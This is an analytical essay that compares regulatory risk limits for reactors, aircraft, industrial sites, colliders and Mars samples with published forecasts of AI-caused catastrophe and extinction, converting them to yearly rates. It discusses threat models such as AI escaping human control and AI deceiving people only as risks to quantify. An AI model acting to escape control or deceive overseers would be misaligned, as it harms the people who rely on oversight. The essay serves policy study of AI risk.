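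Current estimates may still be right. Japanese operators now calculate core-damage frequencies of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, after Japan imposed much stricter rules, and old accidents are a poor test of rebuilt plants. But experience cannot confirm such figures soon. To show with 95% confidence that the frequency is below 1 in 100,000, the world's reactors would need to run for about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, or some 700 years at the current rate. Testing Britain's objective of one large release in 10 million reactor-years would take far longer. At these levels, the chance that the analysts have missed a cause of accidents can easily exceed the frequency they calculate. The estimates are more useful for finding the weakest part of a design than for establishing how safe the plant is overall.

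Aviation's limit is numerically smaller than the nuclear target, and there is more experience to check it against. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* summarises US guidance for large aircraft, which allows a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, less than once in a billion flight-hours. Less serious failures may be more frequent. The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators derived it by dividing a total of one catastrophic failure in 10 million flight-hours among about 100 possible kinds. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year at that total would have a 3 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic system failure, three times the core-damage target for an existing American reactor. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so they can check the total against real accidents, but the rate of one in a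 billion for a single kind of failure still rests mostly on calculation.

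## Limits proposed for risks to all of humanity

No regulator designed its limits for events that could kill billions of people, so a limit for AI catastrophe has to be derived another way. One could extend the limits for industrial accidents to larger death tolls, or apply the ordinary limits on individual risk. Scientists have also compared man-made risks with natural ones and examined past decisions about whether a small chance of global disaster was acceptable. The resulting limits range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10²² per year.

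### Extending the frequency-fatality lines

An AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the people alive, which is at least 830 million. At that toll the British line, with its slope of −1, allows a frequency of:

0.01 / 830,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per year

This is 1 in 83 billion per year, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, which gives:

0.001 / 830,000,000² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ per year

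Hong Kong's and Australia's lines level off well before death tolls this large, so their limits are the same as for a few thousand deaths. The table's last column multiplies each limit by 830 million to give the average death toll it would allow.

| Line | Highest tolerable frequency per year, 830 million deaths | Average deaths per year at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, existing dams | 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 |
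| Hong Kong | About 1 in a billion | 0.8 |
| Britain | 1 in 83 billion | 0.01 |
| Netherlands | 1 in 690 billion billion | About 1 trillionth |

No engineer could show from test results that a system met the British or Dutch figure, since confirming even a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year would take centuries. This can make the method seem absurd at this scale, and a similar worry led the Australian committee to flatten its risk-limit line for dams.

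The British figure is less strange than it looks, because it allows an average of one death per century, the same as HSE's line allows a chemical works whose only possible accident would kill 100 people. Rejecting the figure means claiming either that a death counts for less when many people die together, or that the AI industry deserves a larger allowance than one chemical works. The case for a larger allowance is good, because HSE wrote its limit for a single site. If the world had 10,000 such sites, they would cause an average of 100 deaths a year in total. Giving the whole AI industry that allowance would raise the limit to about 1 in 80 million per year. The choice of allowance is the main weakness of the British extrapolation, because it can change the limit by a factor of 10,000.

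The Dutch line is much harder to defend. Under a slope of −2, 830 million deaths in one event are equivalent to 690 million billion separate deaths, which is millions of times the number of people who have ever lived. Social disruption cannot account for so much extra harm. This is a reason to reject a slope of −2 at this scale, but not to reject the idea that limits should tighten as the toll rises.

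With a slope of −1, the limit is so strict that a developer could comply only by showing that its system had no way to cause the catastrophe, not by estimating how often safeguards fail.

### Extinction as a risk to each person

The limits on individual risk can be applied without extrapolation. HSE's ceiling for the public would allow an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, and its floor is 1 in a million. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity and everyone were equally likely to die, the two figures would be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The American cancer standard would allow an extinction risk of only about 1 in 70 million per year.

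HSE's limits are very loose when applied to extinction. A risk at the ceiling would mean a 1% chance of extinction per century and an average of 830,000 deaths a year. Even at the floor, the average would be 8,300 a year. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes nearly the same calculation for a single AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. He gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He does not treat the calculation as decisive, because the argument comes close to Pascal's wager.

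A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people die in a single event. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr observed that the two reflect different social values, which often conflict. HSE addresses the conflict with a separate limit for major accidents, but no regulator has set one for extinction.

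Individual limits also don't count the people who would have been born later had humanity survived. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Each person's risk of death is nearly the same in both cases, so the two are nearly equal under an individual limit. Kent thinks the difference is large, but says there has been too little debate to know what most people believe.

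The individual ceiling leaves out so much that it is best used as a minimum test. An extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 per year would be too high even for people who cared only about their own chance of dying.

### Comparison with natural extinction risk

Humanity already faces some chance of extinction from natural causes, and some scientists would accept a man-made risk if it were smaller. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how large the natural risk could be from the time humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is *r*, the chance of lasting that long is:

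e^(−200,000*r*)

If *r* is 1 in 87,000, the chance is about 10%, and if *r* is 1 in 14,000, it is less than one in a million. The natural rate is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and the same reasoning applied to it puts the rate below about 1 in 870,000. Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result, but the researchers concluded that such a bias was unlikely to change it much.

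These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Kent considered a large asteroid the greatest known natural hazard whose probability scientists could reasonably estimate. He used an estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for an asteroid 10 kilometres wide. Some people might survive the impact, so he put the extinction risk between that figure and 1 in a billion per year. Physicists and officials at the particle accelerator laboratories Brookhaven, in the United States, and CERN, in Europe, discussed using an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk below about 1 in a billion per year.

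Later asteroid surveys revealed a weakness in this test. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives the chance of a 10-kilometre impact in an average century as 1 in 1.5 million, or 1 in 150 million per year. He puts the chance for the whole of the next century about a hundred times lower, at below 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have now found almost all asteroids of that size near Earth and none is on course to hit it soon. A limit tied to the current asteroid risk would therefore have become about a hundred times stricter because of better telescopes, even though the artificial hazard had not changed.

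Kent objects that one risk does not justify another that people could easily avoid. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for arguing that this number was negligible compared with the number of natural deaths.

HSE's ceiling for the public is only about 1% of the average background risk of death, and its floor is about 0.01%. Applying the same percentages to a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year would give a ceiling of 1 in 10 billion per year and a floor of 1 in a trillion. By HSE's standards, a man-made risk as large as the asteroid risk would therefore be far too high.

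### Compton's three in a million

The best-known precedent comes from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's account, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

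Kent doubts that any calculation could have produced Compton's figure of three in a million. The physicists' report gave strong reasons to think the reaction impossible but did not give a probability. Häggström notes that its last sentence still called further work "highly desirable". When Kent asked about the number in 2000, Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton seems never to have corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and regarded it as roughly the highest risk he would accept.

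This is a weak precedent for a limit. One man chose the number in secret during a world war, when he feared what the enemy might do. It applied to a single decision, not to each year of an industry's operation. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it also implied about 7,000 expected deaths.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, revived the precedent in 2025. He and three students called for a compulsory calculation of the chance that a highly advanced AI would escape human control, PC Gamer reported. The Guardian's report gave Compton's figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter than the three in a million that Buck published. Whichever figure is right, calculating the risk can settle whether to release a system only if someone has also decided how much risk is acceptable.

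People can differ enormously on what that number should be. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction probability a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson puts his own at 2%, more than 6,000 times Compton's figure. He reasons that humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save it from some of them. If AI did lower the total chance of extinction, a limit that counted only the risk AI added could leave people less safe.

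Häggström warns against applying such a number to one model at a time. If each release carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Extinction would then be slightly more likely than survival. A limit for all of humanity therefore has to apply to the combined risk from every developer's models, or shrink as more models are released.

### Colliders and killer strangelets

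In 1999 a few people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle collider at Brookhaven, might destroy the Earth. It would smash gold nuclei together, and the debris might include a "strangelet", a lump of a hypothetical kind of matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing, whereas a positively charged one would repel them and do no harm. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, quotes physicists who said the result could be a ball with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

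A panel of physicists reported to Brookhaven that theory "firmly excluded" the disaster. The panel also offered evidence that did not depend on theory alone: the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays hitting it in collisions much like RHIC's. In the revised report, the panel used this evidence to put the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years below 1 in 50 billion on the most favourable assumptions, but only below 1 in 100,000 on the most cautious. A second panel, at CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars and got a main bound of 1 in 50 million.

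Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might be good enough, but he objected to claims that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. With 6 billion people then alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 60,000. He argued that governments would not approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk with the same expected toll is at least as bad. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The Brookhaven panel had first said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it removed the phrase and declined to judge what bound would be acceptable.

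The bounds were upper limits rather than estimates, and the true risk may have been zero. The Moon's survival rules out a high risk of catastrophe but is consistent with either a very low risk or none. Kent tests a bound by asking whether people would be happy to proceed if the risk really were that high.

To find an acceptable level, Kent started from a British rule for nuclear waste. As he read it, nobody may impose a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that kills about five people. He then reduced the probability in proportion to the number of deaths:

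0.000001 × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

He also gave a limit that counts future generations. If the population stays at 10 billion, each person lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth may remain habitable, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. That is about 10 million times the number of people alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. He called counting future generations controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

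Kent's first figure is about 2,000 times stricter than HSE's line extended to the same toll. Both reduce the allowed frequency in proportion to deaths, so the whole difference comes from the starting point. For an accident with five deaths, HSE's line allows 1 in 500 per year and Kent allows one in a million. The waste rule actually limited the risk to the most exposed individuals. Its firm ceiling was 1 in 100,000. One in a million was the level down to which operators had to keep reducing the risk, and also a separate cap for rare natural events. If Kent had started from the firm ceiling, the limit would have been ten times looser.

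Some people told Kent that limits this low would halt science. He replied that nobody had identified which activities would have to stop, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of smaller experiments could have tightened RHIC's bounds considerably. A harder problem is that the safety argument itself might contain a mistake. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent calls even a one-in-a-million probability of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out global catastrophe. An argument with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong cannot, by itself, establish that a risk is as low as 10⁻¹⁵.

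### Containing samples from Mars

Space agencies have faced a similar question about rock from Mars, which might conceivably contain living organisms. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) recommended that a mission keep the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.01 micrometres or larger below one in a million.

The figure limits the chance of a leak, not the chance of a global disaster. A leak would cause a disaster only if the particle carried a living organism that could survive on Earth, spread and do great harm. If a leak had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a mission at the limit would carry a 1 in 10 billion risk of one. The Mars rule is therefore much stricter than Compton's figure, though the two numbers are similar. Like a core-damage target, it substitutes for a limit on a harm that is much harder to estimate.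 An AI version would limit the chance that a system escaped its developer's control, whatever it might do afterwards.

### Russell's 1 in 100 million

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit for the risk of extinction caused by AI. Whitworth reports his reasoning in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell supposes that an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year. Extinction is worse, so he sets its acceptable chance lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

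The nuclear premise is a thousand times stricter than the US core-damage target and ten times stricter than the limit in India and the Netherlands. Russell gave Whitworth no source for his number. It matches HSE's 1992 objective for large releases of radioactivity, so he may have had in mind a target for such releases, which are much more serious than a meltdown inside an intact containment building.

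The table uses his second step, which makes the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the nuclear figure, but with a different starting point.

| Nuclear figure | Per reactor-year | Resulting limit for extinction, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core damage, US | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| Core damage, new reactors in many countries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
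| Core damage, India and the Netherlands | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Russell's meltdown figure | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The second step is very lenient. Extinction would kill about 80 million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 100, yet Russell tightens the limit by a factor of only 10 to 100. Tightening it in proportion to deaths would give about 10⁻¹⁵ per year from his own unusually strict nuclear figure, which is close to Kent's result. It would give about 1 in 830 billion from the ordinary US target, which matches HSE's line for extinction. Russell's limit is easiest to defend as the highest risk anyone could accept, since few people would dispute that extinction is at least ten times worse than a meltdown.

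His figures also mix two units. Nuclear targets apply to each reactor, whereas a limit on extinction presumably covers all AI. If each of 400 reactors had a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown, the yearly chance of a meltdown at any of them would be 1 in 25,000.

The last step depends on how risky AI is. "100,000 to a million times too dangerous" implies an extinction risk of about 0.1% per year, or 10% over a century. If the same 10% risk fell within a decade, the multiples would be about ten times larger.

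Russell used a different argument for the same number in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on". He said that people would accept a level closer to 1 in 100 million per year as reasonable. Kent used the same figure as the estimated frequency of impacts by 10-kilometre asteroids. Russell's asteroid argument does not rely on the doubtful nuclear premise, but all of Kent's objections to the asteroid test apply to it.

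The trial did not test either argument. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's testimony, which it called "dystopian". NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge then barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe before the jury. Russell still testified for Musk, and SecurityWeek reports that he described the "winner take all" struggle over AI as itself a threat to humanity.

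Outside court, Russell has presented the figure as one of several risk limits. He urged governments at a summit in Delhi to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In a webinar summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggested that an AI system impersonating a human might be tolerable once a month, while the chance of extinction should be limited to perhaps 1 in 100 million per year.

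Russell said in the same webinar that technology companies object to any such requirement because they do not know how to comply with it, and he answered that nobody would accept this excuse from the makers of nuclear power stations, medicines or aircraft. But he also testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how current systems work. If developers had to prove compliance before release, his limit would therefore block any advanced system built by current methods, even a safe one. Russell accepts this, and suggests that training giant models nobody understands may be the wrong way to build AI for high-stakes uses.

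## Where AI catastrophe estimates fall against the limits

A forecast can be compared with a regulatory limit only if it specifies how many people die and by when. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has recently produced such forecasts. The panel began in 2025 with 339 AI experts, who answer new questions every few months. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, mostly short-term ones.

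### What the expert panel forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecasts, which assume neither scenario.

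The institute published probabilities, not yearly rates, and did not compare them with regulatory limits. The conversions below are therefore not the institute's. They use the constant-rate formula and count from the middle of 2026, which leaves 4.5 years to the end of 2030, 24.5 to the end of 2050 and 74.5 to the end of 2100. For the overall forecast of 5% by 2100, the rate is:

−ln(1 − 0.05) / 74.5 ≈ 0.00069 per year, or about 1 in 1,450

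Such an event kills at least a tenth of humanity, so each person's yearly risk of dying in one is at least a tenth of this rate, or about 7 in 100,000. The table gives the median expert's forecasts and the range of yearly figures they imply.

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Catastrophes per 10,000 years | Yearly risk of death per 100,000 people, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
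| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 14 to 22 | 14 to 22 |

In the units of the last column, HSE's floor is 0.1 and its ceiling for the public is 10. Even the slow scenario is about 20 to 40 times the floor, so a regulator using HSE's bands could not call the risk broadly acceptable. The slow and overall forecasts fall in the tolerable band, and the rapid forecasts are above the ceiling.

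The experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The overall median is just below the ceiling, so a large minority of the experts probably gave forecasts above it.

How much weight each scenario deserves is uncertain. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in 2025 gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, though a reader who checked the underlying report disputed this summary. Recent experience favours the faster scenario. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, but that AI experts had underestimated it too.

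The institute also collects forecasts from AI models, one of which matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In September, the median forecast of four leading models was a 0.01% chance of AI catastrophe within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are slightly higher than the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. The models' forecasts also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

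An average rate can obscure changes in risk over time. In the models' short-term forecasts, the frequency is 1 in 10,000 for the first year, but about 1 in 700 per year from then until the end of 2030. Each person's minimum risk therefore rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 7,000 per year. It starts well inside HSE's tolerable band and exceeds the band's upper limit before 2031. A regulator who assessed only the first year would miss this fourteenfold increase.

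### The lowest estimates

Superforecasters gave much lower figures in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of them AI specialists. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the participants' median forecasts for AI. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

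| Forecast made in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' extinction forecast for 2030 is the only one in the table below HSE's floor. It gives a total chance of one in a million over the 8.2 years from the end of the tournament, or about 1 in 8 million per year. Someone arguing that regulators would ignore the risk of extinction from AI could cite this number.

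The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, which implies a risk to each person of at least 1.2 in a million per year, slightly above the floor. Their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply that the yearly chance of extinction is more than 100 times higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030. Their 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is 49 times the floor and half the ceiling. The AI experts' 3% averages about 1 in 2,600 per year, nearly four times the ceiling.

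The 16 superforecasters who best predicted other participants' forecasts in the tournament were more sceptical, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.001%. Their forecasts imply a risk of death below the floor until 2030, even counting deaths from catastrophes short of extinction. But they put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 0.46%, which raises each person's average risk to at least 16 times the floor.

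The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Existential catastrophe can include outcomes that leave people alive. If it meant extinction, the sceptics' figure would be about 1 in 60,000 per year, 16 times HSE's floor. The concerned group's figure would be about 1 in 350 per year, nearly 30 times the ceiling.

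The tournament also gives some idea of how many people an AI catastrophe would kill on average, which matters because the 2026 conversions assume the minimum of a tenth. Among the AI experts, the chance of extinction by 2100 was a quarter of the chance of catastrophe. If a quarter of catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed exactly a tenth, the average toll would be:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% ≈ 33%

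The superforecasters' figures give an average of about 26%. These averages are rough, because they divide one median by another, and cautious, because many catastrophes short of extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Applying them to the panel's overall forecasts for 2026 raises each person's yearly risk to between 17 and 27 in 100,000, about two to three times the ceiling. The overall forecast therefore stays in the tolerable band only if AI catastrophes rarely kill much more than a tenth. The slow forecasts give a yearly risk of between 5 and 13 in 100,000, a range that includes the ceiling.

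### AI researchers and laboratory staff

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked about a different outcome. In autumn 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and asked random subsets of them for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

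Only one version of the question had a time limit. The 655 people who answered it gave a median of 5% within 100 years, or about 1 in 2,000 per year. If every such outcome killed everyone, that would be five times HSE's ceiling. People could survive disempowerment, so the risk of death is lower by an unknown amount, but it would still exceed the ceiling if at least one in five of these outcomes were extinction.

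The mean answer was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. The median was also 5% when the question set no time limit, but 10% when it mentioned only human inability to control AI. The second figure should have been lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, and the difference in wording may have caused the gap.

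Some people who build AI systems give much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1 in 95 per year, which is 105 times HSE's ceiling for the public and ten times its ceiling for workers. It also roughly equals the average person's yearly risk of dying from all causes, so on Hubinger's estimate AI roughly doubles that risk.

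Axios points out that a lab insider's 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, the converted rate looks more precise than it is. Even so, Hubinger's figure would have to overstate the risk by more than 100 times for the actual risk to be below the ceiling.

Other well-known estimates lack information needed for the conversion. Axios reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, but gives no date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades. These claims are very different, and nobody can convert the number without knowing which one Amodei meant.

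### A smaller AI disaster

The 2026 panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to result from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon.

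The experts' forecast implies one such event about every 25 years, and the superforecasters' forecast implies one every 20 years. The constant-rate formula suits these forecasts well because both groups gave an even chance that the event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035, almost exactly as a constant rate would predict.

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is 1 in 5,000 per year. The experts' rate is about 200 times that limit, and the superforecasters' rate is about 250 times. Even the public's rate, one event every 57 years, is nearly 90 times the limit.

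These factors overstate the breach for two reasons. The forecast includes events that HSE's limit does not cover, such as a cyberattack on banks that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. It also covers every AI system in the world, while the limit applies to one site. If ten developers shared the AI risk equally and half of the events killed 50 or more people, each developer would exceed the limit by a factor of 10 to 12. If only one event in 20 were that deadly, each would be close to the limit. The 62% and 70% figures for the smaller event are therefore weaker evidence of a breach than they appear.

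### Why a study by MIT researchers resists conversion

Some of the highest published probabilities cannot be placed on these scales. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

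The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, but none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or damaged something intangible, such as democracy or privacy, on the scale of a civilisation. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They acknowledged that the thresholds might not be equally serious, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

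Suppose that the whole 21.5% referred to events that kill exactly a million people. The rate would be about 4.8% per year, and each person's risk would be:

0.048 × 1,000,000 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 6 in a million per year

That risk is within HSE's tolerable band. But the same 21.5% would also fit if the experts were thinking only of financial losses, which would make the risk of death zero, or of a billion deaths, which would make it 58 times HSE's ceiling.

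The 24 probabilities cannot be combined into one. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

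Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing two US dam safety guidelines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, changes "many" to "most established" frameworks. The judgment is sound if the catastrophe kills a million people, because a 10% chance over five years is about 2% per year, some 2,000 times the Australian limit for dam failures that kill 100 or more people. The same judgment does not follow for a financial loss that kills nobody, because limits of this kind are based on deaths.

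### The estimates against every limit

The next table compares five estimates with the main regulatory limits and with some limits proposed for humanity as a whole. "27× over" means the estimate is 27 times the limit, and "8× under" means it is an eighth of the limit. The superforecasters' figure is their 2022 forecast of extinction by 2030. For Hubinger's estimate, the table uses exactly 10% within a decade. The three panel columns use the 2026 forecasts to 2100; using the forecasts to 2030 or 2050 instead would change their ratios to the limits by less than a factor of two. For the limits on individual risk, the panel columns assume that only a tenth of humanity dies, so those ratios are minimums.

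| Limit, per year | Superforecasters, to 2030 | Panel, slow | Panel, overall | Panel, rapid | Hubinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Risk to one person** | | | | | |
| US cancer standard, 1 in 70 million | 9× over | 1,900× over | 4,800× over | 9,900× over | 740,000× over |
| US reactor goal for prompt deaths, 1 in 2 million | 4× under | 54× over | 140× over | 280× over | 21,000× over |
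| HSE floor, 1 in a million | 8× under | 27× over | 69× over | 140× over | 10,500× over |
| US cancer upper figure, 1 in 700,000 | 12× under | 19× over | 48× over | 99× over | 7,400× over |
| HSE ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 | 820× under | 3.7× under | 1.5× under | 1.4× over | 105× over |
| HSE ceiling for workers, 1 in 1,000 | 8,200× under | 37× under | 15× under | 7× under | 11× over |
| **Frequency of the event** | | | | | |
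| HSE maximum for a major disaster (1992), 1 in 1,000 | 8,200× under | 3.7× under | 1.5× under | 1.4× over | 11× over |
| HSE, 50 or more deaths at one site, 1 in 5,000 | 1,600× under | 1.4× over | 3.4× over | 7× over | 53× over |
| US reactor core damage, 1 in 10,000 | 820× under | 2.7× over | 7× over | 14× over | 105× over |
| Australian dams, 1 in 100,000 | 82× under | 27× over | 69× over | 140× over | 1,050× over |
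| Russell's limit for extinction, 1 in 100 million | 12× over | – | – | – | 1 million× over |
| Hong Kong, about 1 in a billion | 120× over | 270,000× over | 690,000× over | 1.4 million× over | 11 million× over |
| British line extended to the same death toll | 100,000× over | 22 million× over | 57 million× over | 120 million× over | 9 billion× over |

The extended Dutch line and Kent's limits are stricter than the extended British line, so all five estimates exceed them by even more. Compton's limit of three in a million applied to a single decision, so the fair comparison is with a total probability. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030 is a third of Compton's limit, and Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times as high as the limit.

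The factors in the lower half of the table compare the frequencies of very different events. On the panel's overall forecast, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 830 million people is 3.4 times HSE's limit for a 50-death accident at one industrial site. It is seven times the US regulators' goal for core damage at one reactor, which need not kill anyone. Some of the excess comes from comparing a whole industry with a single plant. However, 50 deaths is a tiny fraction of 830 million, and on the extended British line the excess is far too large for this to explain.

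HSE's ceiling for the public corresponds to about a 0.7% chance of extinction by 2100, and its floor to about 0.007%, or 1 in 13,000. For a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the figures are about 7% and 0.07%. A 1% chance that AI causes extinction this century would therefore exceed the risk that HSE normally allows one plant to impose on its neighbours.

The panel's answers can also be tested against a limit modelled on the US safety goals for reactors, which allow a plant to add no more than 0.1% to people's other risks. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. AI would then add roughly 43% or 200% to the risk from all other causes, which is 430 or 2,000 times the reactor allowance. No regulator has applied the percentage to global catastrophes, and the other causes include avoidable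 dangers, whose existence hardly justifies adding another. But unlike the other comparisons, this one still holds if forecasters exaggerate the risk of every kind of catastrophe by the same factor, because the ratio between the risks does not change.

### If the estimates are a hundred times too high

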